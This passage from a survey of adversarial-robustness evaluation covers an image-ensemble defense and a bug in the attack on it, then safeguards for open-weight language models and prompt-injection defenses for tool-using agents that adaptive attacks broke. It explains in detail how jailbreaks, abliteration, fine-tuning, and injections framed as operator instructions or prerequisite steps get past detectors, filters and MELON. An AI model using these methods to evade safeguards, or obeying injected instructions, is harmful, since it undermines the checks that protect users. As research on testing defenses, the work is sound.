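Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" logits of 5 and 3, 4 and 1, and 0 and 20. The attacker has fooled only the third, but the average logits are 3 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", so "dog" wins. After the first step of CrossMax, the scores are 0 and −2, 0 and −3, and −20 and 0. The second step changes nothing because the highest score for each label is already 0. The median scores are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

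### What the defense claimed

The strongest version combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a bound of 8/255. At the time, the leaders on RobustBench scored 73.71% and 42.67%. With a little adversarial training, the defense's accuracy rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have put it first on both datasets.

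"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and said the defense had not been tuned against it. But the evaluation used only 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for the main CIFAR-100 results. With 128 images, a score of 72% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 80%, so the CIFAR-10 ranking was unreliable. The defense also makes random choices, and RobustBench excludes such defenses because standard attacks can overestimate their robustness.

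Fort and Lakshminarayanan also hypothesised that a network whose adversarial images look meaningful to people will be robust. Attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target label, whereas attacks on an ordinary network usually produce what looks like meaningless noise. After testing CrossMax with its steps removed or reordered, they concluded that it was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients" (another term for obfuscating them).

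### The attack, and the bug in it

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) countered that the defense does mask gradients, because of its randomness and how it combines predictions. CrossMax bases each label's score on whichever predictor currently ranks third, and another predictor may take that place as soon as the image changes, which can mislead PGD. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered this switching a strength.

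Zhang and colleagues then attacked the defense with standard adaptive techniques, using up to 20 rounds of PGD to refine the image. In their first report, in November 2024, they found that the defense's remaining accuracy was near zero.

That figure was wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, got different results and then examined the attackers' code. Within each round, their code correctly kept every pixel within 8 brightness levels of that round's starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's output and measured the change from there instead of from the original image.

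For example, a pixel with an original value of 50 could reach 58 in the first round. It should also have stopped at 58 in the second round, but the code let it reach 66. After 20 rounds, it could reach 210, a change of 160 levels. Fort ran the code and measured maximum changes of about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 30.5 after four. One of the attack's images had changed by 83 levels, which anyone could see. A change of 160 levels is more than enough to turn every picture the same grey, so we can learn almost nothing about the defense from near-zero accuracy at that size.

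Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised for it publicly two days later. Zhang and colleagues found that the defense still lost most of its claimed robustness with the bound enforced. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The researchers warn that adaptive evaluations can also contain bugs.

This mistake was in the attack, whereas the one Dhillon and Carlini had found was in a copy of a defense. The planted-example test could not be relied on to catch it, because that test looks for attacks that are too weak, and this attack broke the rules in the attacker's favor. Measuring how far each finished image is from the original is much simpler and would have caught the mistake.

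Fort still disputes how weak the defense is. He says that the first report attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook, and that his full model is much stronger. His own attack, properly bounded, left the full model with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. If the figure is close to 20%, it is less than half the accuracy first reported for the defense and well below the leaderboard's top result in 2024, 42.67%.

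He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that his attack had altered within the bound. The network classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed when choosing from a short list of labels. If an attack changes what a picture shows, the network isn't wrong to change its answer. RobustBench assumes this doesn't happen within its bounds. Fort says it happened fairly often with his model, but he gives no rate, and two selected images with a short list of answers are not enough to estimate one.

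## Jailbreak and tampering safeguards for open-weight models

When a developer publishes a language model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model in private. In most of the image tests, attackers could only change the input, but someone who holds a model's weights can also edit them or train the model further. The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*, the defender commits to a safeguard before release, while the attacker studies the released weights and then decides how long to keep training.

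Some researchers have tried to protect open-weight models by controlling or monitoring their activations. Others have tried to train models so that later training can't easily undo their safety.

### Circuit Breakers

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful text if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed disrupting the model's internal computation whenever it starts to produce such text. They argued that this would work whatever attack was used, so they would not have to train against particular attacks.

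A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents a token as a long list of activations. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to minimise

$$c_s \, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_0(x_s),\, r(x_s))\big) + c_r \, \|r_0(x_r) - r(x_r)\|_2$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful text, $x_r$ is a harmless one, and $r_0$ and $r$ are the activations of the original and the new model. The first term uses the cosine between the two models' activations on harmful text, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4), for example, new activations of (4, 3) would score 0.96 and new activations of (4, −3) would score 0. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so moving past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. The second term keeps the activations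 on harmless text close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

A model should be unable to finish a harmful answer if its activations leave their usual direction partway through. With this defense, the average attack success rate across ten test conditions fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on a test of conversational ability barely changed. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to conversations with a single exchange.

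One of the ten conditions was an attack that needs the weights. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Typed text can only produce the embeddings of real tokens, but an attacker with the weights can feed in any numbers. This lets gradient attacks take small steps, which they can't do in ordinary text. Zou and colleagues called this attacker unrealistically strong, yet they reported that the attack rarely succeeded against their defense.

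An unlimited attack that fails is one of the warning signs from 2018. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, therefore suspected the attack and made three changes to it:

1. They replaced its optimiser, which was very sensitive to the step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as PGD does.
2. They started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of repeated letters.
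3. They generated 20 answers for each harmful request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

| Attack success rate on embeddings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, without Circuit Breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Original attack, with Circuit Breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also counting any of 20 answers | 100% | 100% |

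Schwinn and Geisler did not tune any of these changes. The third gives the attacker more chances, which makes the results less directly comparable with the original figures. That is fair for open weights, since anyone running the model can generate 20 answers. But with 20 answers, the automatic judge is also more likely to misclassify at least one harmless answer as harmful. They checked a random sample of 20 answers by hand and found one such mistake, on a request where other answers had succeeded anyway.

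The new attack also succeeded every time against three models without Circuit Breakers, so the defense offered no measurable protection against it. Schwinn and Geisler agreed that embedding attacks are unrealistic for models whose weights stay private. Their result overturns the claim about embeddings but is little evidence about jailbreaks typed as ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to break the same defense with text jailbreaks. Zou's team released the code and models and helped Schwinn and Geisler with the re-test.

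### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield monitors activations to detect jailbreaks. It computes a "toxic" score, which measures how much a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" score, which measures how much they resemble those of known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

$$s_{\text{toxic}} \ge T_{\text{toxic}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{jailbreak}} \ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

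According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), JBShield's developers tested the defense on Llama-3-8B against an adaptive attack and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate. The attack was a modified version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. The developers did not describe the modified objective in detail or release code for it.

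An attacker can evade the rule by lowering just one of the two scores. Derya and Sunar first tried an attack that lowered the model's tendency to refuse and ignored the detector. It succeeded only 6.1% of the time, because JBShield flagged nearly every prompt. They then added a term to the attack's objective that lowered the toxic score. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every prompt, but the toxic score almost never reached its own threshold, so JBShield let nearly all the prompts through. The success rate averaged 46.2% over five settings, with a high of 53.4%. When they recalibrated JBShield with different amounts of data, the success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

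These percentages leave out requests for which the attack found no candidate prompt. In its best of the five settings, the attack found candidates for 88 of 100 requests and succeeded on 47. An attack on the toxic score alone succeeded with half of its 94 candidates, also 47. These results are weak evidence for Derya and Sunar's view that an attacker needs both parts of the objective. JBShield can also adjust the model's activations as well as flag prompts. With that component switched on, the combined attack's best result in the five settings fell to 30.7%.

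Derya and Sunar designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. RTV measures how closely the activations align with this direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It then measures how far these numbers are from the usual patterns for harmless and plainly harmful requests, accounting for how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. RTV flags prompts that are too far from both patterns. It lets plainly harmful requests through because the model should refuse those itself.

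RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. This was a weak test, because Derya and Sunar had designed RTV after studying that attack. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked, adding a term that pulled the 15 numbers towards the harmless pattern. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that suppressing refusal moves the activations away from the harmless pattern, so the attack's two aims conflict.

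This is much better evidence than JBShield had, but there are several reasons to expect a stronger attack:

- Most runs used up nearly all of their 600 steps, so a longer search might have found more.
- Of the five weights that Derya and Sunar tried for the new term, the smallest worked best, and an even smaller one might have worked better.
- Both reported attacks aimed for the harmless pattern, although RTV also passes prompts that match the harmful one.
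- The attacker could only add tokens. Bailey and colleagues had used embedding attacks to evade detectors that applied the same distance to raw activations, and Derya and Sunar left such attacks on RTV for future work.

The RTV evaluation also covered only one model. On some standard jailbreaks, RTV did worse than JBShield. It caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, which uses another language model to write fluent jailbreaks, while JBShield caught 77%. JBShield had an advantage, though, because it used examples of each type of attack, which RTV does not need.

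### Training a model to survive retraining

Neither defense was designed to withstand fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on examples they choose. A few steps of fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusal training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method intended to make a safeguard survive hundreds of steps. Six of the researchers had also worked on Circuit Breakers.

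TAR adapts adversarial training, but the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the input. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is a fine-tuning attack drawn from a training collection $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ are the weights after the attack. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the released model keeps its general abilities. At each training step, the defender simulates several 64-step attacks, measures the damage and changes the original weights to reduce it. Differentiating through a whole attack may not be feasible, so Tamirisa and colleagues use a straight-through estimate, as Athalye and colleagues did to attack JPEG compression.

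The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, the loss became very high for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token worked throughout the simulated attack.

The tests of knowledge restriction used multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%. Averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the biosecurity score was 35.2% with TAR and between 61.3% and 66.0% with four other methods. But TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects.

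TAR was less reliable than its average suggests against fine-tuning at some learning rates and against methods that adjust only a small number of parameters, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. The Circuit Breakers version of the same model did worse than either, at 84.8%.

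### Small changes to the test

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined the defenses TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, repeating the attacks with different random seeds was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests, as was changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning data.

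None of these changes requires an attack designed for the defense. Anyone fine-tuning a model has to choose a seed and a schedule, and an attacker who fails with one choice can try another. Qi and colleagues warned that tests can easily make such defenses look more durable than they are, and advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models they have tested rigorously.

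A later version of the TAR paper cites this work and thanks Qi and four co-authors for discussions. In it, Tamirisa and colleagues still claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They respond to the known weak spots in general terms, saying future work could easily address them because they had shown that targeted repairs were possible.

### Attacks without retraining

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether attackers need to fine-tune at all. A model learns a lot of harmful material in its original training, and refusal training may hide that material without removing it. They tried two well-known types of attack that involve no further training: prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer, and abliteration, which suppresses the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal.

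They tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM, a "self-destructing" defense by Yuhui Wang and colleagues, trains a model so that the gradient for learning harmful answers points against the gradient for useful ones. If an attacker then trains the model to be better at harmful tasks, it should get worse at everything else.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for three sets of harmful requests, first without an attack and then with abliteration.

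| Requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but TAR on HarmBench started at 29%. That result is also unreliable, because another table in the same paper gives 77% for what appears to be the same attack. Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect on models of this size.

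The scoring favored the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of abliteration and counted a request as broken if any version worked. When they chose a single version in advance, using separate requests, it succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely above TAR's 5% without an attack. With ten versions chosen in advance, the figures were 70% and 15%. SEAM therefore clearly fails whether the attacker gets one try or many, while TAR's result depends much more on the number of tries. The TAR model was also much less capable, answering 47.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

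Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of the defenses. For TAR, they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, far fewer than the 64 Tamirisa and colleagues had used when developing it, and they trained it to preserve refusals, which had never been its strongest use. Tamirisa and colleagues had also said that they considered only fine-tuning attacks, not jailbreaks. Kuo and colleagues' attacks therefore fall outside TAR's threat model and do not refute its claim, but they show that the claim does not cover easier methods that anyone with the weights could try first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a later conference paper, likewise calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete test, because users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with much less effort.

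Kuo and colleagues proposed a partial fix that simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small model, Gemma-3-1B, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues returned to fine-tuning and varied only how long the attacker trains. They surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each relied on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some defenses keep a model's safety stable under small changes to its weights or activations, which protects the model only while its weights stay close to the released ones. Others simulate a short attack, remove information from the model's current activations, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behavior, as SEAM does.

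During the defender's training, the loss function corrects the weights whenever the protection weakens. After release, the attacker chooses the loss function, so this correction stops and each training step can move the weights further from the region the defender prepared for. An image defense trained within a perturbation bound would have the same problem if the attacker could keep enlarging the bound.

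To test this explanation, they applied six of the defenses to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. TAR and SEAM were not among the six. Each attack lasted 3,375 steps, and an automatic judge scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making a harmful request. In every run the model's score was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372.

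That count includes increases as small as 0.022, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defenses had made almost no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Some protection remained in other tests. A defense called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout every attack, but it had reduced the model's accuracy on a set of general questions from 66.4% to 42.5% before any attack began. In other runs, the attack restored harmful behavior but also made the model less capable. With VAA on Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so an attacker who wants a capable model would gain little.

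Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run, although Qi and colleagues had shown that changing the seed can reverse the conclusion about whether a defense works. The Zloczower team also acknowledges that its longest attack was finite, so VAA's protection of Zephyr might fail under a longer one.

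## Prompt-injection and jailbreak defenses broken in 2025

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read a user's email, look up files, send messages or make payments. Someone attacking an agent usually has much less access than someone who holds a model's weights and can retrain it. Often the attacker can only plant a prompt injection in something the agent will read, such as a review or a calendar invitation.

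Two studies from 2025 tested defenses against prompt injection, and one also tested defenses against jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks broke every defense tested, some almost every time and others only about half the time.

### Eight defenses for tool-using agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tailored an attack to each of eight defenses. They knew of no earlier study that had attacked agent defenses this way.

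The researchers used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent calls a tool for its user and the tool's result contains an attacker's instruction. Half of the instructions told the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and half told it to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B, and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to call tools. Without any defense, the plain instruction succeeded in 56% of cases with Vicuna and 9% with Llama.

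Most of the attacks build on GCG, the token-swapping method used against JBShield. Here, GCG optimises a string next to the planted instruction until the agent's reply is likely to begin with a call to the attacker's tool. The attacker needs white-box access to the agent and the defense.

| Defense | How it works | Attack fitted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | A small classifier labels tool results as safe or malicious | One string that fools the agent and the detector |
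| Language-model detector | Asks a language model whether the result contains an attack | One string that fools the agent and the detector |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | A string built from left to right to read more like ordinary text |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords outside text before the agent reads it | An extra string that makes the paraphraser preserve the first one |
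| Warning | Tells the agent to ignore instructions in tool results | GCG with the warning in place |
| Delimiters | Puts marks around the tool result | GCG with the marks in place |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | GCG with the repeated request in place |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the agent on attacks that it resisted | GCG on the retrained agent |

For the two detectors, Zhan and colleagues minimised a joint loss:

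$$L = \alpha \, L_{\text{attack}} + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{detect}}$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and $L_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two losses have equal weight. Carlini and Wagner beat image detectors the same way in 2017, by searching for a single input that fooled both the classifier and the detector. When the detector and the agent tokenized text differently, the attack alternated between optimization steps for each.

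Every attack succeeded more than half the time. Only six of the defenses were tested with Llama, because its input format already separated tool results from the rest of the input. With Vicuna, the fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the tailored ones.

These results combine the effects of two changes, because the tailored attacks use an optimised string and also fit it to the defense. For two of the defenses, Zhan and colleagues also tested strings optimised without regard to the defense. With Vicuna, these strings succeeded 24% of the time against the perplexity filter, compared with 76% for tailored strings. Against paraphrasing, the rates were 53% and 79%, so most of that attack's success did not depend on tailoring. With Llama, tailoring greatly raised success against both defenses, from 22% to 61% for the perplexity filter and from 8% to 54% for paraphrasing.

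The 50% figure also comes from short tasks. On 16 cases from AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark with simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools, the attack succeeded 9 times against the undefended Llama agent, 7 times against the warning and 5 times against the language-model detector. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the longer inputs, which averaged 3,823 tokens instead of 1,033, made the strings harder to optimise. They did not test combinations of defenses or measure how much each defense interfered with ordinary work.

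### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested defenses on much more capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and mostly without using gradients. They released their study in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues later published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The October version describes most attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
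2. Score each one by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method for proposing new ones, and repeat.

They argue that existing methods are enough to break these defenses if the attacker adapts those methods carefully and puts enough resources into them. They don't claim that the loop is new, and they used it in four forms.

Nasr and colleagues used GCG for the gradient form of the attack, against only one defense. GCG takes a lot of compute because its standard settings are 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens.

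In the reinforcement-learning form, a second language model writes the attacks and learns from the results. Nasr and colleagues gave this attacker the methods section of the paper describing the defense. It sent a text to the defended system, saw the response and a score, and then tried again, for five tries per session. They ran 32 sessions for each sample and took the best score from each. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization then adjusted the attacker's weights. It compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

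$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four sessions score 2, 4, 4 and 10, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the values of $A_i$ are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the text from the last session more likely and the text from the others less likely.

In the search version of the attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones, while its weights stay fixed. A separate language model rates each result from 1 to 10, because knowing only whether an attempt succeeded would not tell the attacker which failures came close. The program stores the best attempts in a grid sorted by length and diversity, so that one successful style does not crowd out the rest. Each search could use up to 800 queries.

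In the human form, people do all four steps themselves.

### Eight defenses on AgentDojo

The twelve defenses fall into four families, which use prompts, training, filters or secret information. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses by running the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Seven are added to an existing model, and the table gives their results with three models. The eighth, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model. The "fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

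| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |
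| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |

The standard fixed template failed against an undefended GPT-5 Mini in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 75% of them. A developer could therefore put a useless filter in front of the model, test it with only the template and report a perfect score.

### Defenses that add a prompt

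Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to focus on the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, as in Zhan's study. Nasr and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time with some models. The search succeeded at least 95% of the time with every model except GPT-5 Mini.

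Both defenses are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Reminding the agent of its task does nothing to stop this, and may give it a reason to comply.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting offers no improvement over an undefended model. Their results support this for Gemini and Llama but are less clear for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They ran the search once per scenario and say results vary a lot between runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. They expect more runs would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

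Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) is a jailbreak defense. Its developers used gradients to optimise a prompt that stops a model from answering harmful requests, training it against a collection of existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and their gradient attack 96%. The prompt could block the attacks it was optimised against, but it did not generalise to new ones.

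### Defenses that train on known attacks

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign try to teach a model the difference between instructions and data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) explains that StruQ puts untrusted data in a separate type of message. The software that assembles the model's input keeps the data inside that message. But the model still has to learn to ignore any instructions in the data, and an attacker can write text that looks like the start of a trusted message.

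Nasr and colleagues used StruQ's own test, in which the attacker adds text in front of the data and tries to make the model output a fixed phrase. Their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case. Most of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator. The model followed instructions in the data even though the software had kept the data in the right place.

*SecAlign* (2024) trained models on pairs of answers instead, and claimed strong security even against optimised attacks that it had not trained on. Meta-SecAlign uses the same training with two changes. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and supplies the word "omelette" as data. The trainer adds an unrelated question about the history of yoga to the data. The preferred answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Training then minimises

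$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r(y_l)}{r(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the input with the injection. The ratio $r(y)$ divides an answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, by its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to these ratios. The two models are identical when training starts, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626.

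SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. Some agents then produced no output at all. In one comparison on Llama-3.3-70B, the agent completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when the injection always came last in training, and 84.5% when its position varied. The fixed attacks never succeeded against the first version, but an agent that produces no output can't carry out injected instructions either. Meta-SecAlign therefore varies the position, and uses the original model's own answers as training examples.

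Chen and colleagues report that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time against the finished 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. In Nasr's tests, the fixed template succeeded 5% of the time and the search 96%. The training did slow the search, which needed a median of 37 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded, compared with 14 for the Llama model that Meta-SecAlign started from. Chen's team has published the weights, so an attacker can practise on a private copy, where neither number would be much of an obstacle.

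*SecAlign* says that its defense is not a standalone solution, and the current version of the Meta-SecAlign paper calls the work an initial step. But a reader who saw only the 2% figure would have expected the defense to have far more than a 4% chance of resisting an adaptive attack.

Nasr and colleagues also broke Circuit Breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal computation on harmful text, on all the HarmBench requests they tried. They explain the failure of this whole family of defenses by pointing to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed and only training against attacks optimised during training gave lasting robustness.

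### Filters

A filter checks a model's input or output and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell harmless prompts from known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product whose design is not public.

Nasr and colleagues gave their search each filter's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against every filter except PIGuard, where it reached 71%. It got past Protect AI's detector using only the detector's outputs, whereas Zhan and colleagues had needed the weights of a Protect AI detector to beat it.

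The successful injections mostly looked like routine office messages, such as a request to log a change or notify an organiser. Whether such a message is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user wants. A filter without this context can block the message only by also blocking many genuine messages like it.

The Protect AI and PIGuard filters each cut the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard cut it by only two percentage points, although Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness. PromptGuard also did little against the fixed attack, which succeeded 26% of the time with it and 30% without a filter. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it is unclear how much of that resistance would remain if someone adjusted it to let more ordinary work through.

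Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked when they combined several safeguards. Their main results cover each filter in front of Meta-SecAlign, where the search succeeded 64% to 95% of the time, but not several filters in a row. They still think filters are somewhat useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Defenses that rely on a secret

DataSentinel and MELON both run a hidden test on the incoming data. DataSentinel gives a separate language model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead, so DataSentinel flags the text as an injection.

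In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained this model adversarially. They searched for injections that would take over the main model without disturbing the key, and trained the detector to catch them. They reported that it detected both existing and adaptive attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, it had missed almost none.

For the re-test, Nasr and colleagues gave the main model one task, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and tried to make it do another, such as detecting spam. They rewarded their attacker both for switching the task and for leaving the key intact, with a weight of 1.5 on the key. At first the attacker made no progress. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. By the end, the main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense, and the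 detector let every attack through.

The winning texts redefined the model's task, rather than telling the model to drop it, so that answering the user's question also answered the attacker's. DataSentinel's result complicates the lesson from image classifiers, because its developers had followed that lesson and optimised attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues say, though, that such training gives robustness only against the kinds of attack it includes.

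Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, started from the idea that a hijacked agent stops caring what its user asked for. In symbols, after a successful injection,

$$P(\text{next action} \mid \text{user's task, tool results}) \approx P(\text{next action} \mid \text{tool results})$$

MELON runs the agent a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's task with a neutral request, such as summarising the results. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the day's meetings, and a planted email tells the agent to send bank details to a stranger. A summary doesn't require sending anything, so if the agent writes to the stranger in both runs, the instruction must have come from the email.

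The hijacked agent may act sooner in the second run because it has no real task to finish first, so MELON keeps a list of every tool call from that run and compares each new call in the normal run with the whole list. It converts the calls into vectors and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the new call and any listed call is above a threshold. It does not raise an alarm for tool calls that appear only in the second run, since the injections behind them failed to divert the agent from the real task. Zhu and colleagues reported that MELON, combined with an extra defensive prompt, cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32%.

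The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about the defense. By chance, it found texts that made the agent act in the normal run but not in the second one. When they described MELON's design to the attacker, it soon did this deliberately by writing instructions that applied only if the agent was not making a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%. Such an injection breaks the assumption in the formula because the hijacked agent's next action still depends on the user's task.

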